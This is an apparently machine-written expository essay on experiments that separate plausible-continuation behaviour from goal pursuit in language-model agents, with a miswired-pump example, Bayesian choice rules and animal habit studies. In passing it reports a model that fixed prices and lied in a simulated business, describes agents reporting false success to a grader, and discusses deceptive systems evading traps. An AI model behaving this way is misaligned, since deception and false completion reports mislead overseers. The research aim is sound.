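# Tasks that separate the plausible next step from the step that achieves the goal in language-model agents

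## What a language-model agent might be aiming at

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. Given a request, it may search files, run code, fill in forms or operate equipment. Such agents often do what a competent person would do. The model may produce a sensible action because such actions usually come next in the text it learned from, or it may select the action for its effects. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in most tasks, so distinguishing them requires a task in which the step that usually comes next does not achieve the goal.

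### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pre-training, it receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a piece of code, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the true continuation slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The task is harder than it may seem. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the procedure for long multiplication, and that continuing a story about two colleagues after the same job requires some model of what each colleague wants.

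A model that has only been pre-trained can act as a rudimentary assistant if it is given a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant and left to write the assistant's next line. In post-training, developers then use rewards to make the model more likely to produce preferred responses and less likely to produce inaccurate or harmful ones. A person, another model or an automatic check may judge the responses. How much this phase adds to the model's abilities is unsettled. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that reward mostly draws out existing abilities. They also cite a study in which small models seemed to acquire new abilities from training on hard chess puzzles.

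The model described so far only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs some of that text as commands and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program combines instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, until the model requests no more tools and writes a message to the user, such as a one-line report that the requested file is now in place. A coding agent's main product is usually the code it has changed, but the loop ends when the model writes that final message, even if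 the file is missing.

### Three candidate targets

A system's *target* is whatever its choices serve to bring about, and the evidence for it comes from how those choices change when conditions change. A language-model agent has three candidate targets. A *text-directed target* is met when the output fits the preceding text, whatever happens outside the text. An *approval-directed target* is met when a reader or grader accepts the output, whether or not the task is done. A *world-directed target* is met only when the environment is in a particular state, whatever the text says about that state.

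Training gives some reason to expect each of these aims. Pre-training rewards a model only for matching the text. Post-training rewards what the judge accepts, and a judge who reads only the final message can accept a false one. Reward can also produce systems that select actions for their results. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random parameters reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with no human games to imitate, so their skill cannot have come from predicting human moves.

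Ordinary tasks cannot distinguish between these possible aims, because competent text about a task tends to contain the steps that complete it. A repair manual, for example, describes repairs that work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that pre-training text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a model may learn how the world responds even though its training objective never mentions the world. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) emphasizes that this training teaches a model how text continues and never directly supervises what follows an action. Both descriptions are right, and both fit an agent that performs well on familiar work.

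Even striking behaviour may not show what an agent is aiming at. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Selection for profit would produce this behaviour, but so would a good predictor of the many stories in which ruthless businessmen act this way.

### The miswired pump

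In an invented example, an agent handles maintenance tickets at a waterworks, and one ticket asks it to switch off a running pump. The agent can press buttons marked ON and OFF, read a flow meter, and write in the ticket. Its prompt includes a log of the last ten button presses and the flow after each one. A supervisor reads the meter herself and closes the ticket when the flow has stopped.

With normal wiring, the flow in the log drops to zero after every press of OFF. Whichever of the three targets the agent has, it presses OFF and writes "pump stopped". The words fit the ticket, the supervisor accepts the result, and the pump is off.

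Now suppose that an electrician has crossed two wires, so that ON stops the pump and OFF starts it. In the log, the flow drops to zero after every press of ON. The labels, the ticket and the supervisor stay the same. The *usual action*, or plausible continuation, is the most probable next step, given what came before, in the text or behaviour on which the model was trained. Here it is presumably OFF, since in nearly all writing about machines, people who want a machine off press OFF. The *effective action*, in this case ON, is the step that most raises the chance of reaching the goal state under the rules actually in force.

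A *divergence task* is built so that the usual action and the effective action differ, as they do on the crossed panel. Its *matched control* is a version changed as little as possible so that the usual action is also the effective one, as on the normally wired panel. The control matters because a press of ON proves little by itself. An agent might press ON because the prompt lists that button first, and it would then press ON under normal wiring too.

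When the panel's wires are crossed, a text-directed agent presses OFF and reports success. A world-directed agent presses ON. An approval-directed agent also presses ON, because the supervisor can see the meter and will not close the ticket while water is flowing. To separate approval from the state of the pump, another variant keeps the crossed wires but replaces the supervisor with software that closes the ticket and ends the session as soon as the words "pump stopped" appear.

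| Target | Normal wiring, supervisor sees the meter | Crossed wiring, supervisor sees the meter | Crossed wiring, "pump stopped" closes the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-directed | Presses OFF, writes "pump stopped" | Presses OFF, writes "pump stopped" | Presses OFF, writes "pump stopped" |
| Approval-directed | Presses OFF, writes "pump stopped" | Presses ON, writes "pump stopped" | Writes "pump stopped", with or without pressing anything |
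| World-directed | Presses OFF, writes "pump stopped" | Presses ON, writes "pump stopped" | Presses ON, checks the meter, then writes "pump stopped" |

No single column identifies an agent's target. In the last column, an approval-directed agent might well press OFF before writing, since pressing it has no downside, and it would then look exactly like a text-directed agent. The change between columns distinguishes the two, because the approval-directed agent finds the right button when someone is watching the meter and stops looking for it when the words alone are enough. The world-directed agent has its own reason to write last, since closing the ticket ends its chance to press anything. When the words alone are enough, each of the other two agents leaves a false success, a claim of completion that the recorded state of the pump contradicts.

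A real experiment would be less tidy than this example, mainly because the usual action depends on all of the preceding text, not just the label. If someone taped a note to the panel reading "wires crossed, press ON to stop", ON would become the plausible continuation, and the task would no longer be a divergence task. A strong enough predictor might draw the same conclusion from the ten lines of the log. An experimenter therefore needs evidence about which action is usual for the model being tested, and intuition about buttons is weak evidence. The agent's first press is also more informative than its recovery from a wrong one. Once the agent has pressed OFF and the meter still shows a flow, that reading is part of the prompt, and ON becomes a plausible continuation because people in stories generally try the other button when one fails.

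### What the word "target" claims

The definition of a target follows an idea from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). *Discovering Agents* uses causal models to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition. It is optimal for reducing the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A case closer to the pump is a thermostat attached to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat keeps switching the heater as before, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

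They add two qualifications. First, the system has to be aware of the change, meaning only that information about it has reached the system. The prompt contains the log for this reason, since an agent with no means of recognising a crossed panel could not be faulted for pressing OFF. Second, it matters where the adaptation happens. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with its design process does qualify. Similarly, a model that had practised on thousands of crossed panels would press ON out of habit, and the adaptation would have happened in its training. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, but its prompt grows with every meter reading, so its choices can still change within one task, and a divergence task tests whether they do.

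A claim about an agent's target is a claim about how its choices depend on their consequences. It implies nothing about consciousness. It also doesn't imply a lasting desire, because an agent's choices may depend on the state of the pump throughout one ticket but not the next.

It also leaves open what inside the system produces the pattern. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one end, the model is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the assistant character whose lines it predicts. At the other, the model has goals of its own and plays the character. If the engine simulated a sufficiently careful operator, it would press ON and check the meter, and its choices would follow the pump as closely as those of any other world-directed system. We can distinguish this from plain text prediction by behaviour only where the plausible operator would make a mistake.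 Marks and colleagues are unsure where current models fall on the range, and note that agency has no well-established definition.

### Failing to pursue an outcome and failing to work out how

An agent that presses OFF on the crossed panel may still have a world-directed target, since it may have failed to work out from the log that ON stops the pump. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of a bad action, which can all look the same from outside: the agent may represent the current state wrongly, it may prefer the wrong outcome, or it may have the right information and preferences but not act on them.

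One way to check is to give the model the same log and ask which button stops the pump. If it answers OFF, the wrong press probably reflects inability. If it answers ON but presses OFF when acting, inability is a poor explanation. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The model had to calculate a score for each option using a standard formula and then act on the scores. It identified the right option in its written reasoning 89% of the time but did not reliably choose it, which the paper calls a knowing-doing gap. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. These three cases are only an illustration, and the reports came from separate queries, so the model had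 access to the information but may not have used it when choosing the move.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures the distinction by comparing an agent's result with two benchmarks: what it would get by acting at random, and what it would get if it fully used the abilities it has shown on smaller subtasks. The score is the agent's gain over random action divided by the gain that full use would bring. For example, if towers averaged 15 cm under random action, 17 cm under full use of ability and 16 cm for the agent, the score would be 0.5. An agent that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

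In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random error, so repeated measurements helped. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Most models fell short of a full score, though for the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the shortfall was too small to be certain. The tests date from March and April 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

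The method assumes that the model can see how the subtasks combine; otherwise poor planning would be mistaken for lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues inspected the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although some tasks needed a hint. They also measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the same models to keep their outputs short and to finish promptly, and either tendency would discourage a model from measuring the same block a tenth time. On the waterworks panel, an agent that presses OFF without comparing the log with the labels could be able to read the log, and its haste could serve a goal that wasn't in the ticket.

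## What theory predicts when the usual action and the effective action differ

An agent that presses the wrong button may have the wrong target, or it may have misread the log. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know what each kind of agent would do if it had read the log correctly. Four simple choice rules predict this. In each, *h* is the history, all the text the model has received or written so far; *a* is a possible next action; and *S* is the event that the goal state occurs. At the waterworks, *S* is the pump stopping.

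### Four choice rules

A *plain predictor* takes each action as often as that action would come next in its training text, with probability P(a given h).

A *success-conditioned predictor* also assumes that the attempt will succeed. An engineer could build one by training a model on records labelled "success" or "failure" and then starting every prompt with the label "success". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action:

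P(a given h and S) = P(a given h) × P(S given h and a) ÷ P(S given h)

The divisor is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

A *goal pursuer* takes the action a with the highest P(S given h and do(a)). The term do(a), from the mathematics of causation, means that the system itself brings the action about. P(S given h and a) is the success rate in the records where someone took that action. The two numbers can differ if the people in the records knew something that h leaves out, but we assume for now that they are equal.

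A *reward-trained policy* comes from post-training with an added penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual penalty is a constant β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities, π(a), have moved from the old ones. Training then looks for the π that maximises

average of r(a) − β × average of log[π(a) ÷ P(a given h)]

where r(a) is the reward and both averages run over actions drawn from π. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so r(a) − β log[π(a) ÷ P(a given h)] must have the same value for every action. Rearranging gives

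π(a) = P(a given h) × exp(r(a)/β) ÷ Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, which is the goal pursuer's rule when the reward is success. If developers instead use a yes-or-no filter, which discards unacceptable outputs and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, the result is conditioning. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to statistical physics and to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

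The reward r in the formula need not match S. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula holds both for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards based on automatic correctness checks. If the raters read only an agent's final message, a small β therefore produces an agent that efficiently pursues their approval.

### How much weight typicality keeps

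The rules are easiest to compare in log-odds. Call the usual action U and the effective action E. The log-odds of E are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of U, so a positive value means that the system favours E. Let T, the typicality term, be log[P(E given h) ÷ P(U given h)]. It is negative in a divergence task, since U is the more probable continuation. The log-odds of E are then:

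- for the plain predictor, T;
- for the success-conditioned predictor, T + log[P(S given h and E) ÷ P(S given h and U)];
- for the reward-trained policy, T + [r(E) − r(U)]/β.

Typicality keeps its full weight in all three rules because T has a coefficient of exactly one. If E became ten times rarer relative to U in the training text, its odds would fall tenfold under each rule. A small enough β makes the reward outweigh T but doesn't change T's coefficient. The goal pursuer gives T no weight and chooses only by which action is more likely to succeed.

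Suppose that the usual action has probability 0.95 and succeeds 10% of the time, while the effective action has probability 0.05 and succeeds 90% of the time. The plain predictor takes the usual action 95% of the time, and the goal pursuer never takes it. The success-conditioned predictor weights each action by its probability times its success rate, which gives 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for the usual action and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the effective one. It therefore takes the usual action 0.095 ÷ 0.14 of the time, or about 68%. In log-odds, the effective action starts at −2.94 and conditioning on success adds only 2.20, so the usual action remains more likely.

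The reward-trained policy depends on β. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the usual action has an average reward of 0.1 and the effective action 0.9, and the policy chooses them with equal probability when β is about 0.27.

| Rule | Takes the usual action | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain predictor | 95% | 14% |
| Reward-trained policy, β = 1 | 90% | 18% |
| Success-conditioned predictor | 68% | 36% |
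| Reward-trained policy, β = 0.1 | 0.6% | 89% |
| Goal pursuer | 0% | 90% |

In this task the reward-trained policy with β = 0.1 is almost indistinguishable from the goal pursuer. An experimenter could separate them by making the effective action rarer. If its probability fell from 5% to 0.01%, the reward-trained policy would take it only about 23% of the time, while the goal pursuer would still take it every time. A high rate of effective actions in one task is therefore weak evidence that typicality no longer affects the policy's choices. The evidence would be stronger if the rate stayed the same when the experimenter changed typicality but kept the chances of success fixed.

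Tasks with deterministic outcomes can't distinguish a success-conditioned predictor from a goal pursuer. On the crossed panel, OFF never stops the pump, so a predictor that has inferred this from the log gives OFF a probability of zero, however common OFF is in the training text, just as a goal pursuer would avoid it. A task can separate the two only if the usual action sometimes works.

### Predicting a successful author

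So far each action has been an independent draw, but real text is written by authors who have habits. Suppose that 95% of authors always take the usual action and 5% always take the effective one. The transcript shows only that the current author has succeeded twice, not which action they took. An author who takes the usual action succeeds twice with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and one who takes the effective action does so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Weighting these by the share of each type of author gives 0.0095 and 0.0405, so the plain predictor now takes the effective action about 81% of the time.

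This predictor has inferred who is probably writing and continued in that author's manner, without comparing the consequences of the two actions. It would still pass a divergence task that counted only effective actions. Each success in the transcript multiplies the odds by nine, so a third success would raise the figure to about 97%. A prompt that introduces the model as an expert with an excellent record could have a similar effect.

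After two failures instead of two successes, the plain predictor's chance of taking the effective action falls below 0.1%. A goal pursuer would still take that action every time if the failures had not changed its estimate of what each action does.

The same multiplication appears when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own successful attempts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) represent each round as replacing the current policy with that policy conditioned on success, and they prove that repeating this converges on optimal policies. In the numerical case, the share of effective actions would rise from 5% to 32%, 81% and 97% over three rounds. Prediction and filtering can therefore produce a model that behaves like a goal pursuer on the tasks it has practised. If someone then reversed the success rates, it might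 keep taking the action that used to work, like the model that had practised on crossed panels.

### When conditioning on success rewards luck

Some reinforcement learning agents use the success-conditioned rule directly. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict actions from records of past play, each labelled with the total reward it earned. The operator then specifies a high reward and lets the model act. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this method can fail badly when chance affects the outcome.

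The paper's simplest example has three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. The training records come from random play, so each action is equally common. Among the episodes that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and a third took this gamble and won. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time, and its average return is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5), or about −0.17. More data of the same kind cannot help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions for episodes that ended with a reward of 1, and those episodes exclude the gambles that lost.

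The success-conditioned predictor in the numerical case has the same problem. It takes the usual action 68% of the time because that action produced many of the successes, even though it succeeds only one time in ten. Its predictions treat success as certain, but it succeeds only 36% of the time.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained in this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that someone reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded. Winning a gamble violates this condition, since the win reveals how the dice fell. Their remedy, ESPER, first sorts the records into clusters. It trains the sorting against a second model that predicts the environment's next state, penalising any clustering that improves those predictions, so that cluster membership carries no information about luck. It then trains the agent on each cluster's average return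 instead of the individual returns.

In the gambling example, a suitable clustering groups episodes by the action taken. The gamble is then labeled −2.5 even in episodes where it won, so an agent conditioned on an average of 1 always takes the sure payment. ESPER earned the full 1.0 on this task, while ordinary return conditioning earned −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won about 80% of its games, and the return-conditioned agent won about 60% at best. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned agent. One weakness of ESPER is that it needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment's dynamics.

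In the numerical case, the remedy would label the two actions with their average effects, 0.1 and 0.9. A predictor conditioned on 0.9 would then take the effective action every time, as the goal pursuer does. A predictor therefore gives typicality its full weight when it is conditioned on the outcome itself, but can avoid this when it is conditioned on an action's average effect.

Luck also complicates the Bayesian reading of reward training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the exponential formula applies to an agent's whole trajectory, the full sequence of its states and actions. Multiplying each trajectory's probability by exp(reward/β) favours trajectories in which chance events in the environment raised the reward. In the numerical case, the effective action would make up at most 32% of the reweighted trajectories, however small β became. But training can change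 only the agent, not the environment's luck, so the best policy it can reach depends on average reward, as in the table.

A success-conditioned predictor can also choose poorly because its early choices reflect how the players in its data went on to act, not how it will act itself. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play diamonds throughout. But only a quarter of random players who start with a diamond go on to play two more, so success is twice as common after a heart. A predictor trained on these players and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always play the remaining two diamonds if it started with one.

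### When the author knew more than the model

P(S given h and a) and P(S given h and do(a)) differ when the people in the training records had information that the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained only on the choices and results learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

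Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It opens box 1 with probability one half. If it then treats this choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, which is the probability given the action. The correct probability, given do(action), is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this mistaken inference a delusion. They show that a system can avoid it by treating its own past actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about facts that were hidden from it when it acted. The results of those actions still count as evidence.

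This problem arises whenever a language model continues its own text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model lacks the information to name a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The name is then part of the text the model continues, where it looks like something a knowledgeable author wrote, and the model may go on to write as if it were established.

### Other differences between predictors and agents

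A predictor and an agent should also respond differently to information about what other systems do. Suppose a prompt contains reliable statistics on what most helpful assistants do in similar cases. A model predicting what a helpful assistant would say should move strongly towards the majority, because the statistics describe what it is predicting. An agent trying to be helpful has less reason to move, but it still has some, because the behaviour of other helpful systems is evidence about what helps. Since both should shift, the size of the shift is more useful for comparing two models than for classifying one, and it is uninformative if the model does not believe the statistics.

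Another difference is that a predictor averages over many possible authors, whereas an agent is a single one. Suppose a test tempts deceptive systems to reveal themselves, and 99% of them would recognise the trap. A single deceptive agent would most likely be among that 99% and show no change in behaviour. A predictor of deceptive systems would give some probability to the behaviour of the 1% that fall for it, so an experimenter who took enough samples should see that behaviour. This argument assumes that the agent behaves fairly consistently, because an agent that chose at random between strategies could produce the same mixture.

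Demonstrations might also separate the usual action from the effective one. If a prompt shows a programmer speeding up code only through small local edits, a predictor should keep making them, but an agent trained to make code fast has a reason to make larger changes when they work better.

### The poor-history test

The most practical of these proposals is to fill a prompt with examples of the model's own poor behaviour. A predictor should then perform poorly, because the examples are evidence that the text comes from a poor performer. An agent should still do well, since its earlier mistakes do not change which action works now. The two failures in the numerical case had the same effect on the plain predictor. The general reason, from Ortega and colleagues' analysis, is that conditioning on past actions weights each possible author by how likely they were to take those actions. Treating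 the actions as interventions removes that weighting.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) in effect ran this test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. They judged each new answer by whether it correctly updated the previous total, so an inherited error did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse when it did.

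By contrast, Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering maintained stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may have made these models aim for success instead of continuing the context. They also suggest that the models may simply not have used their earlier answers, since the written reasoning never referred to them and removing the history helped the other models too. A model that ignores its earlier answers would pass this test whether it aims for success or for a plausible continuation.

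Later results suggest that reasoning does not always protect a model. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with a limited reasoning budget. After the models saw a history of mistakes presented as their own, accuracy fell by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on spatial ones, and all three models did worse on the spatial problems. In smaller open-weight models, the loss generally grew as the number of mistakes rose from one to five. The researchers drew these mistakes at random from the wrong options, so many were answers the model would have been unlikely to give by itself.

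In another of their experiments, the models first gave their view on a controversial claim, and the prompt then presented the opposite view. The models switched in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's. Approval-seeking predicts more switching toward the user's view, so this result fits text prediction better. On the coding problems, however, the user had the larger effect. A wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by 45%, compared with 36% for mistakes attributed to the model.

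*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted mistakes in models' reasoning and found that every model sometimes corrected itself within the same answer. Performance still fell substantially in every model except R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The average drop was 78.1% for models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. An earlier study, *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023), found that a type of error was 7 to 200 times more common in a model's continuation when the preceding code contained the same type of error. This is a correlation, and some files may make a particular mistake more likely both before and after the model takes over.

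Poor performance after a bad history does not rule out goal pursuit. An agent might reasonably take a hundred uncorrected wrong answers as a sign that the user wants wrong answers, or that the task has a rule it has missed. Good performance is also ambiguous, because developers can train for it, and recovery may then be the model's usual action after a mistake. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reward training for correct answers left small models vulnerable to bad histories, while adding planted errors to the training raised their accuracy after such histories by 43% relative to ordinary training.

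Comparison with a neutral history makes the test easier to interpret. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), a study of moral choices, measures how far a record of good or bad deeds shifts the log-odds of the next choice relative to a matched neutral record. It also rotates the option labels so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for an effect of the history. If a model behaves better after bad deeds, as if making amends, it is not just continuing the pattern, although it may be predicting a character who feels guilty.

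### The objection from perfect imitation

If a model perfectly predicts a competent agent, these tests cannot distinguish a plain predictor from a goal pursuer. Suppose the author always takes the action with the highest P(S given h and do(a)), and the model knows this. Then P(a given h) is 1 for that action, and the predictor and the goal pursuer behave identically, including after bad histories and on crossed panels. The usual action is also the effective one, so the task is no longer a divergence task for that model. This partly supports the objection that such tests cannot work in principle.

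The conclusion depends on the model's input showing which kind of author it is predicting. In the numerical case, there was still a 19% chance after two successes that the author was of the common kind, and the predictor's choices reflected that uncertainty. The conclusion also depends on the author having no information that is missing from the input. Douglas and colleagues argue that predicting a capable expert usually does not produce an equally capable agent, partly because the expert may have acted on information the model lacks. The prize-or-frog predictor modeled its training data perfectly but still opened the wrong box half the time.

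Training data constrain a predictor only in situations they cover, even when the author is known and no information is hidden. A competent author would rarely write a hundred wrong sums, so the data contain little evidence of what such an author would do after writing them. A predictor could therefore fit its data perfectly and still add another wrong sum.

The objection does hold for a model that accurately predicts a competent author under every change of conditions. Such a model counts as world-directed, like the simulated careful operator at the waterworks. Only tasks that the plausible author would get wrong can distinguish the model from a plain text predictor.

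In such a task, the rule that makes the effective action work should be one that authors in the training data would probably overlook, and the prompt should contain everything needed to discover it. The history should either omit successes and praise that could lead the model to infer an expert author, or contain planted failures alongside a neutral comparison. Experimenters can estimate the usual action by giving the same prompt to the model as it was before post-training. This estimate is imperfect for a commercial model, because outsiders seldom know which tasks it was trained on. Experimenters can remove that uncertainty by training a small model from scratch, for instance on a text game in which every author is known. If the usual action also succeeds some of the time, they can separately vary how typical an action is and how likely it is to succeed, and so measure how much each affects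 the model's choice.

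## Animal experiments on habit and goal pursuit, and their use on language models

Animal psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. A hungry chick may walk up to a food cup because walking brings the food within reach, or simply because the sight of food triggers approach. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in ordinary surroundings. Experimenters have separated them by changing what an action does and what its result is worth to the animal.

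### The looking-glass runway

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty hungry chicks in a straight runway with a movable food cup. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For twenty chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so they had to walk away from the food to reach it, although the usual action was to approach it. If a chick walked 10 cm towards the cup, the cup retreated 20 cm and the gap grew by 10 cm. If the chick walked 10 cm away, the cup followed by 20 cm and the gap shrank by 10 cm.

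The other twenty chicks were a matched control. Their cup also moved with them, but only half as far, so a 10 cm approach closed the gap by 5 cm. Within each set of twenty, ten chicks saw only the cup move, while the other ten walked inside a long box that moved with the cup, so everything they could see shifted.

The chicks had little experience of walking because they lived in small cages that were dark except for five minutes in every hour. At four days old, each one practised eating from the cup while the cup was stationary. After an overnight fast, the chicks had ten trials a day for ten days. A chick had one minute to reach the cup and could then eat for five seconds. It started 7.6 cm from the cup and moved to a more distant start after four successes in a row, up to one that required a walk of 53.3 cm.

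| What moved | How far it moved | Trials in which the chick reached the cup | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | Half as far as the chick | 99% | 4 seconds |
| All visible surroundings | Half as far as the chick | 94% | 10 seconds |
| Cup only | Twice as far as the chick | 35% | 48 seconds |
| All visible surroundings | Twice as far as the chick | 22% | 52 seconds |

The chicks that failed were quick and eager to reach the cup. Some ran after it so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day, Hershberger switched off the motor for ten trials, and all four groups then reached the cup at least 96% of the time.

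When only the cup moved, the chicks first improved and then got worse, which the averages don't show. They learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked where they would meet the cup, and then to turn and eat. All but one succeeded four times in a row from the farthest start. But with practice, they began to turn towards the cup too early and then chased it away.

Chick No. 3 in the moving box showed the other pattern, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head up, sidestepped until the glitter tape above the cup was straight ahead, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others. It succeeded through a routine that kept the cup out of sight, so a high score on a reversed task does not necessarily mean that an animal now responds differently to the misleading cue.

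Hershberger took the results as support for William Powers's theory that animals work like thermostats. On this account, a chick intends to see the cup grow larger and automatically moves to reduce the difference between that intended view and the actual one. In the reversed runway, each correction makes the difference larger, so the chick runs faster and faster in the wrong direction. The theory thus gives the chick a goal but not the ability to choose the movements that serve it. Watson, de Wit and colleagues (2012), in *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances*, instead attribute the results to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that has repeatedly come with food triggers approach by itself. They argue that chicks sensitive to the consequences of running would have learned to run away from the cup.

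Both explanations tie the approach to the sight of the cup, but they disagree about whether a goal lies behind it. The runway experiment cannot settle this, because a fixed link between seeing and moving would produce the same chase with or without a goal. The result may also be specific to very young birds. *Animal emotion* (Paul and Mendl, 2018) notes that nobody has established whether adult chickens can do the task.

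### When pecking cancels the food

In omission training, an animal loses a reward if it performs its usual action. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) recounts that Sheffield first used this method with dogs, withholding food on any trial in which a dog salivated at the signal for food. The dogs came to salivate anyway, and one continued to do so through 800 trials.

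Williams and Williams used the procedure with pigeons. Brown and Jenkins had lit a key on the wall just before delivering grain, and 68 of 70 pigeons pecked it at some point in 160 trials, although the grain came whether or not they pecked. Williams and Williams changed the rule so that any peck at the lit key cancelled the grain for that trial. All ten birds that had this rule from the start began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds, which had previously earned grain by pecking, slowed slightly but kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials.

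Grain never followed these pecks, so it cannot have rewarded them. But grain still followed the light whenever the bird did not peck, and this pairing was apparently enough to keep the pecking going.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key, where pecks cancelled the grain, with a white key, where grain came equally often regardless of pecking. They concluded that the pigeons were sensitive to the cancellation rule even though it did not stop them from pecking. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, add that some birds learned to hold back, and that some of those that could not would peck a harmless second key if one was available. Sanabria and colleagues, using a slightly different procedure, found much less persistent pecking.

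Lesaint and colleagues explain these differences with a model that gives each action two values. One is a planner's estimate of what the action will lead to, and the other is the attraction of the object it is directed at. The model adds the two using weights that vary from bird to bird. The log-odds of pecking then have two terms, much like those of a reward-trained policy, except that the attraction of the light replaces typicality. Lesaint and colleagues set the weights by hand to reproduce the general pattern, so the fit shows only that such a mixture could produce the behaviour. If a language model takes the usual action less often when that action stops working, but still fairly often, a mixture of this kind is one possible reason.

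### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation leaves the action's effect alone and changes the value of its result. Adams and Dickinson, and then Colwill and Rescorla, ran the first experiments of this kind with rats. Paul and Mendl describe the design with an example:

1. The rats learn that pressing a lever produces one food, such as sugar solution, and that pulling a chain produces another, such as pellets.
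2. The experimenters make one food worthless by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which give the rats an aversion to it.
3. The rats can again press the lever and pull the chain, but neither action now produces any food.

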